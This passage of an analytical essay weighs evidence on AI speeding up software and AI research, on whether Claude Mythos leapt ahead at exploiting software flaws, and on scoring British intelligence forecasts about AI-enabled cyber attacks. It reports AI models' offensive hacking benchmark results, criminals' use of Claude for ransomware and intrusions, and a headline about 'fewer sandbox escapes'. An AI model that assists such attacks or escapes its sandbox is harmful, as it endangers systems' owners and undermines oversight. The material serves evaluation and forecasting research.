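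Lines of code also differ in how useful they are. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code most, then gives a U of about 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

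The newer figure of 45 makes the method much less informative. It may not be comparable with the figure of eight, because the baselines, and perhaps the people counted, are different. Even at face value, it gives U = 6.7 in the simple model, but 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12 if σ is 2. Kwa found a stable result only because M happened to be near 7.4, and that stability disappears as code output grows.

More code can also create a backlog for the people who have to check it. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, argues that requirements, review and testing still limit how fast teams deliver software. It cites DORA, a research programme that studies software teams, which linked AI use to both faster delivery and less stable software.

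### Inside Anthropic in October 2026

The newest measurement is of how fast one company's models are improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

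The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as a rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

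The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive. METR's conclusion rests on more than this index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how much the conclusion depends on that other evidence.

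METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, but the people it interviewed did not all agree, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this result is to treat 80 per cent as a share of the growth on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 into 1.2 and 2.4. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a figure as high as 1.7 by November. But the new estimate restates METR's finding, so it should not count as separate evidence in a matrix.

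### Weighing three sizes of speedup

Analysis of competing hypotheses needs a question about one group, one date and one quantity. The developers METR recruited are a better subject than Anthropic's researchers because METR has published its evidence about them in full. The question is therefore how much faster AI made experienced open-source developers in late 2025, averaged over all the work they would normally have done.

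The three hypotheses are little or no speedup (below 1.15 times, including any slowdown), a moderate speedup (1.15 to 1.6 times) and a large one (above 1.6 times). The calculations use speeds of 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 to represent these ranges.

Suppose first that nobody held anything back. The likelihood of a trial result, on a scale where a perfect fit scores 1, is then approximately

e^(−z²/2),

where z is the gap between the predicted and measured effects, both in logarithms, divided by the standard error. For the new recruits, the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.063. A true speed of 1.3 would put their result 3.5 standard errors away from the prediction, which gives a likelihood of 0.002. With no true speedup the likelihood is 0.81. Combining both groups of developers and starting from equal odds, the probability of little or no speedup is over 99 per cent. This is partly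 an effect of the values chosen, since a speed of 1.15, on the border between two ranges, fits almost as well as 1.0.

Now allow for the tasks that developers held back. Let h be the share of normal working time that those tasks would have filled without AI, and suppose that AI does them in a tenth of the time, as in the example of two hours instead of 20. For the new recruits, the time that all their work takes with AI, as a fraction of the time without it, is

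0.1h + 0.96(1 − h).

If h is 20 per cent, this comes to 0.79, or a speed of 1.27, so the same trial result points to a moderate speedup. To reach a speed of 2, the held-back tasks would have to fill 53 per cent of normal working time for the new recruits and 44 per cent for the returning developers. METR says that 30 to 50 per cent of developers held back some tasks, but that is a share of developers rather than of working time, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks were affected. A large speedup is therefore hard to reconcile with the trial, unless the people who refused to take part gain far more than those who agreed.

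The first two rows of the table are likelihoods calculated without allowing for selection. The next four are illustrative judgements, each made assuming that the rows above it in that group are already known.

| Evidence | Little or none | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recruits take 4 per cent less time, at face value | 0.81 | 0.002 | about 0 |
| Returning developers take 18 per cent less, at face value | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.003 |
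| Developers hold back tasks or refuse to join | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| New recruits' result, allowing for held-back tasks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Returning developers' result, allowing for held-back tasks | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Developers report large speedups, allowing for bias | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Last four items multiplied | 0.050 | 0.224 | 0.024 |
| Probability, starting from equal odds | 17 per cent | 75 per cent | 8 per cent |

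Self-reports hardly affect the result. Developers in early 2025 said AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so such reports are likely under all three hypotheses. The reports also reflect the same enthusiasm that led people to hold back tasks, which the table already includes. Someone who took the reports at face value might give them likelihoods of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 under the three hypotheses. That would cut the probability of little or no speedup from 17 to 4 per cent and raise the probability of a large speedup from 8 to 14 per cent.

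The result from the ten returning developers matters more. Without it, the probabilities are 26, 57 and 17 per cent. Someone whom the first trial had made more sceptical, with starting probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, would end at about 30, 67 and 2 per cent. A moderate speedup remains the most likely in both cases, but these figures depend on the judged likelihoods, and a different view of how much work developers held back could reverse the order.

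### Which disagreements disappear

Most of the figures that people set against each other answer different questions.

| Quantity | Group and date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on submitted tasks, measured | New recruits to METR's trial, late 2025 | 1.04 times |
| Speed, self-reported | METR's survey, early 2026 | 3 times |
| Value of work, self-reported | METR's survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
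| Output per researcher, inferred from code | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5 times |
| Speed at own work, self-reported | Anthropic, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Pace of model improvement | Anthropic, October 2026 | about 2 times |

According to Brinsa, the figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. It does not contradict METR's figure of 2, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for the computers to run it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace, which is also compatible with Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for each researcher. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher output raised to the power 0.55 if computing power is unchanged. Under this rule, if researchers produce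 2.83 times as much, research moves only 1.77 times as fast.

Estimates still differ on how much more productive researchers must be to double the pace of AI progress. By that rule, they must be about 3.5 times as productive, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She argues that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments also need computing power, so she squares those figures to get the extra labour required, which gives four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the figure towards ten.

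Cotra remarks that this matches the staff's figure of 12 surprisingly well. But if Greenblatt's rule is right, researchers who were 12 times as productive would improve models 3.9 times as fast, which is above METR's range. The match is evidence for the staff's estimate only if Cotra's model is right, and people who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether it is.

People had also disagreed about the pace itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Scores from unreleased models made it much harder to defend the view, which released models alone could support, that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Better data shifted this part of the dispute, which was about present facts.

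Nobody has good measurements of how far faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's conclusion significant but has the same reservation.

### A trial in which nobody can hold back tasks

More tasks of the same kind would not settle the question about open-source developers, because the problem with the second trial was its sample of tasks. The trial was already precise enough to distinguish no speedup from a moderate one, since the two predictions are about four standard errors apart for the new recruits.

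The best test would have someone other than the developers draw tasks at random from everything a project needs done, including tasks that people now refuse to do without AI. A coin flip would decide whether each developer could use AI. The developers would agree in advance to finish every task, over a short period and for good pay. On average, AI should save almost no time if the first hypothesis is right, about 23 per cent if it makes developers 1.3 times as fast, and 50 per cent if it makes them twice as fast. This design combines fixed tasks with a shorter, better-paid experiment, both of which METR lists among its own options.

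It would be expensive, since one 20-hour task done by hand costs $3,000 at the original rate of $150 an hour. A trial with today's tools would also settle the question only for those tools, and only a trial with the models of late 2025 could settle the original version. A cheaper first step would be to ask developers to log all their work for a few weeks and mark the tasks they would have held back. If those tasks filled only 5 per cent of their normal time, the new recruits' speed would come out at about 1.09, and a large speedup would be very hard to defend.

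An AI company could run a similar test on its own researchers. It could give a new internal model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest, and have judges who do not know which teams had the model rate the value of their results. This would measure how much the new model adds to researchers' work, but not how much faster the company improves its models, because all the teams contribute to the same ones.

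METR had already found both biases and concluded that its estimate was probably too low, so the technique added little about the direction of the error, but it did put a limit on the size. METR wrote that the true speedup "could be much higher" among the missing developers and tasks. The technique required stating how likely the trial result would be under a large speedup, which led to the calculation that about half of normal working time would have to be missing. That calculation does not depend on the ratings in the table, which are debatable, and METR could check it by asking developers how much of their work they left out.

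## Was Claude Mythos a leap in hacking ability?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Sceptics replied that much cheaper models could do the same work. Both sides had good evidence, but much of it concerned different abilities. By June it was fairly clear that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. It is still uncertain whether it was also much better at finding flaws.

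### The claim and the first objections

Anthropic treated the two abilities together in *Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at both. The company said its new model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first, and committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of it.

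The restricted release of Claude Mythos is weak evidence about what the model can do, since a company might restrict a model because it is dangerous or because it lacks the computing capacity to serve customers. Many people took the restriction as a sign of how dangerous the model was, but The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity.

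AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, tested whether finding them required a special model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company gave eight cheap models, most of which anyone can download, the piece of code from the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was harder to find. Only one model identified the whole problem, and another classified the code as safe.

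Fort acknowledged that this was an easier task than searching a whole codebase. A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort retested six models, three times each, on both versions. They raised the alarm in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was therefore

(18/18) ÷ (12/18) = 1.5.

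Suppose one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw. If an alarm is 1.5 times as likely for flawed code as for sound code, it raises the probability of a flaw from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent, so someone would have to check about 670 alarms to find one real flaw. Finding a known flaw in isolated code is weak evidence that a model would be useful in a real search.

Fort replied in *System Over Model* that a good scaffold can filter out false alarms, and described a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine every file and then review its own findings. Three of the models were tested both with and without the scanner. Without it, they flagged the flawed code in nine of nine runs and the repaired code in four of nine, a ratio of 2.25. With it, they flagged the flawed code in six of nine runs and the repaired code in one of nine, a ratio of 6. These samples are tiny, but the scanner also searched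 the whole FreeBSD kernel and found new bugs, at least one of which a maintainer confirmed. All of AISLE's work that weekend cost less than $100.

### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, provided the sceptics' best-known example. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As he explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), his team found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

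He also gave reasons for caution. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws had been fixed before Mythos started. Curl is also only one program, and Mythos might do better on others. The report described about 20 bugs in all, with few false alarms. The result counts against the idea that Mythos could find serious flaws anywhere, but it cannot show how Mythos compares with the earlier tools, which had easier flaws to find.

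### Two abilities and two versions

The third objection was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, seemed just as good at hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* based this on results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models.

AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73 per cent of expert-level puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A year earlier, no model had solved any puzzle at that level. AISI also ran The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation had no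 active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended system.

GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. But by May AISI had received a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

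Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that one source of the confusion was the existence of two versions of Mythos. Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version, but several published tests had used the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. People who said Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equal were right about the early version.

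The simulated networks alone could not have shown this convincingly. If two models with the same chance of success made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, one would lead the other by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. Harder tests gave better evidence.

### When a test is too easy

Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the models were saturated, meaning that the best models scored so near the maximum that the benchmark could no longer separate them. A common model of test scores shows why this hides real differences. If a model has ability a and a task has difficulty d, its chance of success is

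1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

When a − d rises from −1 to 0, the chance of success rises from 27 to 50 per cent. The same gain in ability from 3 to 4 raises the score only from 95 to 98 per cent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

AISI's longest tasks had this problem, because Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a low token limit, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them under the same limit. On the benchmark CyberGym, where a model must show that it can trigger a known flaw, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives scores of 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, reached only 83.8 per cent, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Epoch suspects that problems with CyberGym's questions and scoring have left it essentially saturated well below 100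 per cent. On a harder benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 36.7 per cent.

Researchers published two harder tests of exploitation in May. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model gets 300 turns and three runs per flaw, and a program checks how much control the model gains. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model gained full control in the standard scaffold, though GPT-5.5 did so with two flaws in OpenAI's own scaffold. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws from a wider range of software, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the academics who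 created ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview's score in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, which predicted that score for about November. The 90 per cent interval was 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index therefore supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploitation, although the size of the leap is uncertain.

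### Why did reports of serious flaws rise?

Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code when it wrote its review, so it looked at serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, including users of Mythos Preview. The monthly count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

That looks like strong evidence for a better model, but the $100 million in credits arrived at the same time. A simple model of the search is

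F = q × s^α,

where F is the number of flaws found, q measures the quality of the tools, s is the money spent and α is below 1 because the easy flaws go first. If spending did not change, q must have risen 3.6-fold. If q did not change and α is 0.5, to take an illustrative value, spending must have risen 13-fold. An organisation that had been spending $150,000 on such searches would have needed about $2 million, which is also roughly each organisation's share if 50 of them split the credits equally. Nobody has published what the organisations spent before April or how much of the credits they had used by May. The count can't separate the two explanations without those figures.

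At least two other causes are possible. The organisations may have used better scaffolds, or the publicity may have prompted them to search harder for vulnerabilities with tools they already had. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) quotes Venables, a security executive, who suggested that a company alarmed at having no access to Mythos could run GPT or Claude Opus on its own code and find "a ton of vulnerabilities".

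XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, provided some more direct evidence about the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's tests, and 55 per cent fewer when it could read the source code. But XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

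The table below compares hypotheses about the main cause of the rise in reported flaws. Each hypothesis has its own row, the layout that worked better in the British university experiment. The likelihoods are illustrative judgements, each made assuming the evidence to its left is already known.

| Main cause | Reports rise in April and May | Cheap models find new FreeBSD bugs | Mythos finds one flaw in curl | Mythos misses fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 with more time often matches it for less | Probability, from equal odds |
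|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 17 per cent |
| More spending | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 43 per cent |
| Better scaffold | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 26 per cent |
| Publicity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14 per cent |

The rise in reports was the most striking fact in the dispute, but it is almost as likely under more spending (0.7) as under a better model (0.8), a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. More spending is the most probable hypothesis because of XBOW's finding about cost. Without that column, the first three hypotheses are almost level, at 30, 28 and 28 per cent. One company's private tests are not enough to settle the question, and several causes probably contributed.

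Epoch similarly judged that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were already good at it. Its main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at telling which flaws were serious. Both could matter a great deal, because people have to check what the models report.

### A comparison on equal budgets

A comparison has to hold spending fixed to show whether a better result comes from a better model or from more spending. ExploitBench holds the number of turns fixed, but the cost of a turn varies by model. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. If both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, one attempt with Mythos Preview costs as much as five with Opus 4.6.

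Suppose Mythos Preview finds a particular flaw in half of its attempts. Opus will match it for the same money if

1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.13. A model that finds the flaw only 13 per cent of the time would therefore be just as good a buy, if its attempts are independent. Hacktron, another security company, reports this kind of result, with small models run repeatedly finding more per dollar than large ones in most applications. Its benchmark was based on two flaws, so the finding may not generalise.

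Repeated attempts also produce more false alarms, and the comparison should include the cost of checking them. Suppose two models each get $10,000 and checking a report costs $200. If one model makes 20 reports, 16 of them real, the total cost is $14,000, or $875 per real flaw. If the other makes 100 reports, 20 of them real, the total is $30,000, or $1,500 per real flaw. A model with fewer false alarms could therefore be a real advance in discovery without finding more flaws.

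A good test would take perhaps 20 programs that no AI tool had searched and give every model the same frozen copy, so that none had to work through what another had left behind, as Mythos did with curl. It would run Mythos Preview and an older model in each of two scaffolds, with a small budget and a large one. The programs' maintainers would check the reports without knowing which model had produced them. The four hypotheses predict different results:

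- If the model was the main cause, Mythos Preview should find clearly more at the same cost in both scaffolds.
- If it was spending, the two models should do about equally well, and both should find far more with the larger budget.
- If it was the scaffold, changing the scaffold should matter more than changing the model.
- If it was publicity, the older model should find plenty of serious flaws even with the small budget and the simpler scaffold, because the organisations could have found them earlier if they had looked.

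The test would show what effect each cause can have, but not how much each contributed in April and May. To show that, the organisations would also have to publish their spending and record which tool found each flaw.

### What later evidence did to Epoch's conclusion

Nothing published since June has seriously challenged the finding on exploitation. Mythos 5, released that month, was modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 in its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the tests the company published. These are Anthropic's own results, but they fit the earlier evidence from outside testers and make it unlikely that the stronger checkpoint AISI tested in May was a fluke.

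The evidence on discovery has become less favourable to Mythos. In August Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested it on one type of flaw, in which a program lets one user reach another user's data. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws (14 per cent), which put it 15th of 17 configurations. Claude Opus 5 found 38 per cent. When Mythos reported a flaw, it was right 80 per cent of the time, the fifth-best result.

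Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method. The low ranking may therefore reflect the product more than the model. Semgrep's most useful result came from a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst. Semgrep has an interest in showing that scaffolds matter, because its own product was one of those tested, but such a large difference is hard to dismiss.

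Other work shows how much a scaffold can do. With the one described in *Code-Augur* (2026), an ordinary open-weight model took just over two hours and $1.39 to find a flaw that Mythos had originally reported. But finding a flaw again is weaker evidence than finding a new one, and Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* points out that it means little unless the testers also say how many false alarms they had to go through.

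Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, published by AISLE, credits the company with finding five new flaws in one OpenSSL release and Anthropic with finding one, and credits each with three in FreeBSD. Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws but not at exploiting them, the same distinction Epoch drew. The counts do not show how hard either company looked, so they have the same weakness as the rise in reports that Anthropic's supporters cite.

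Fort also reports that curl's maintainers confirmed 12 more vulnerabilities after the Mythos scan, which suggests that there was more than a little left to find. Epoch's suggestion that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found may still be true. Mythos scanned curl once, while many researchers using many tools searched it afterwards, so this comparison is also between unequal efforts.

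An analyst can add Semgrep's results to the matrix as another column. If the likelihood of those results is 0.3 given a better model, 0.5 given spending, 0.8 given a better scaffold and 0.5 given publicity, the probabilities of the four explanations become 9, 39, 39 and 13 per cent. Spending and scaffolds are now equally likely, and the case for the model as the main cause is weaker than in June. The results concern a later Mythos model and a single type of flaw, so a cautious analyst might move the probabilities only half as far.

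Later counts of reported flaws will not help much in judging whether Mythos was a leap, because access and spending kept growing while the models improved. About 200 organisations had access by June, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*. In August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

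The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic reports that it is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's prices. XBOW's objection about cost may no longer apply, although Mythos's rivals have changed too.

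An equal-budget comparison would be easier to run now than in June. Security teams can apply for access to Mythos, and *SWE-Test* (2026) provides 60 tasks that test discovery, drawn from 16 real programs. Current models are far from mastering them. Seven configurations of Anthropic's coding agent passed an average of 19.3 per cent without feedback and 36.4 per cent when they could see the results of their attempts. Anyone comparing models would therefore have to give them all the same feedback as well as the same budget.

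## British intelligence assessments of AI and cyber attacks, checked against events

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has been forecasting since January 2024 what attackers will do with AI, whereas Anthropic and its critics argued about what Claude Mythos could do in tests. NCSC analysts attach a standard probability phrase to most of their judgements, so some of them can be scored. Of nine judgements from the first two assessments, five have a reasonably clear outcome, and the NCSC was on the right side of four. In the fifth, it wrongly expected that AI would help only attackers who were already capable to write malware.

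### The published assessments

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, looks two years ahead. It assumes no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" and warns that this assumption needs regular review. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. The minister Pat McFadden, quoted in Tech Monitor, presented it as a declassified intelligence assessment. NCSC's third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, appeared in late 2026 and looks ahead to 2028.

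The analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic material, but the first two assessments give no sources for individual judgements. Outsiders therefore cannot check the quality of the information behind the judgements and can only compare them with later events.

Other governments have published fewer forecasts that can be checked against events. Canada's cyber agency includes a similar scale of probability phrases in its national threat assessments. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint statement on 22 June 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the statement warned that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk "over the coming months". This forecast includes a likelihood and a rough date, but "cyber risk" is too vague to check.

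### The yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a probability yardstick, which ties seven phrases to numerical ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5 per cent |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20 per cent |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35 per cent |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50 per cent |
| Likely, or probable | about 55 to 75 per cent |
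| Highly likely | about 80 to 90 per cent |
| Almost certain | about 95 per cent or more |

The CIA's Sherman Kent showed why such phrases need numbers. In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

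Some of the British phrases are just as easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" means close to even odds, though it sounds less likely than that. About three in ten "unlikely" events should happen, but many readers will take the word to mean that something won't. The American standard uses "unlikely" for anything from 20 to 45 per cent.

The NCSC prints the yardstick that assigns numbers to its probability terms only once, near the start of each assessment, so a sentence quoted alone omits them. In May 2025 it judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027, but Tech Monitor reported that they would "likely" do so. The change in wording lowered the reported probability from at least 95 per cent to between 55 and 75 per cent.

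More often, summaries leave out the analysts' doubt. In January 2024 the analysts judged that criminals' use of AI would "likely" contribute to the threat from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The NCSC's press release described the threat as "expected to rise", a phrase that is not on the yardstick.

In November 2026, headlines again left out the uncertainty in an NCSC forecast. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC considered it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) used "will likely face" in the text but "will face" in the headline. The NCSC headed its own news item, *Cyber chief*, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

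AsiaOne's use of "likely" is also incoherent. It applies to AI attacks on infrastructure in general, which include ransomware attacks with AI malware. If those ransomware attacks are highly likely, AI attacks on infrastructure must be at least as likely.

### Nine judgements

The outcomes below depend on how one reads the judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

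| Judgement | Published | Likelihood | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Cannot be scored |
| Less-skilled attackers get much better at targeted phishing by 2025 | January 2024 | Almost certain | Yes |
| Capable groups sell AI-enabled hacking tools | January 2024 | Almost certain | Yes |
| Attackers achieve "more advanced uses" of AI before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | No |
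| AI's help with malware and exploits goes only to attackers who are already capable | January 2024 | Highly likely | No |
| Highly capable states have enough malware to train an AI model on it | January 2024 | Realistic possibility | Cannot be scored |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation for evasion and scale by 2027 | May 2025 | Highly likely | Yes |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | May 2025 | Realistic possibility | Cannot be scored |
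| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | Depends on the definition |

**Phishing.** The best evidence comes from an experiment with 101 participants that Fred Heiding and colleagues published in late 2024. When an AI system researched and wrote the emails by itself, 54 per cent of recipients clicked a link. The rate was also 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, and 12 per cent for generic phishing emails. A novice with such a system would have gained a great deal, but the experiment did not measure what criminals were doing.

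The NCSC was right that criminals would sell AI tools for cyber attacks, but it was mostly predicting that an existing trade would continue. Criminals were selling WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails and malware, in mid-2023, six months before the forecast. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described newer versions on sale through Telegram.

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had not seen attackers use its models to make meaningful breakthroughs in creating new malware. This is weak evidence that attackers had not yet put AI to what the NCSC called "more advanced uses", because OpenAI cannot see what a government does with a private model. The NCSC also did not define the phrase.

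The text of the 2024 assessment says that any gain from AI in malware and exploits would be limited to attackers who are already capable. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal based in Britain who had used Claude to build ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written the core parts without AI. One such case is enough to contradict the assessment's claim. The assessment's summary table also contradicts it, giving novices a "moderate uplift" in the same skills and organised criminal groups only a "minimal" one.

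**Automation.** Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for them to check its claims. The case fits the "scale" part of the assessment well. The evidence on evasion is thinner, although Google reported in the same month that it had found experimental malware that prompted an AI model to rewrite the malware's code to avoid detection.

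### Why the others have no score

The most prominent judgement of 2024, on volume and impact, was a causal claim, so scoring it would require an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without AI. Even the ordinary counts are hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances* gives 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the NCSC's previous annual review, and Constantin gives 80 for the year to August 2026, an apparent fall of 61 per cent. But Daily Maverick (2026) reports that in April the agency's head, Richard Horne, still put the average at about four a week. At that rate, more than 130 would already have occurred since September, so the figures cannot all be counts of the same thing.

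In late 2024, the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. This repeats the NCSC's own forecast in almost the same words, so it is poor evidence that the forecast came true.

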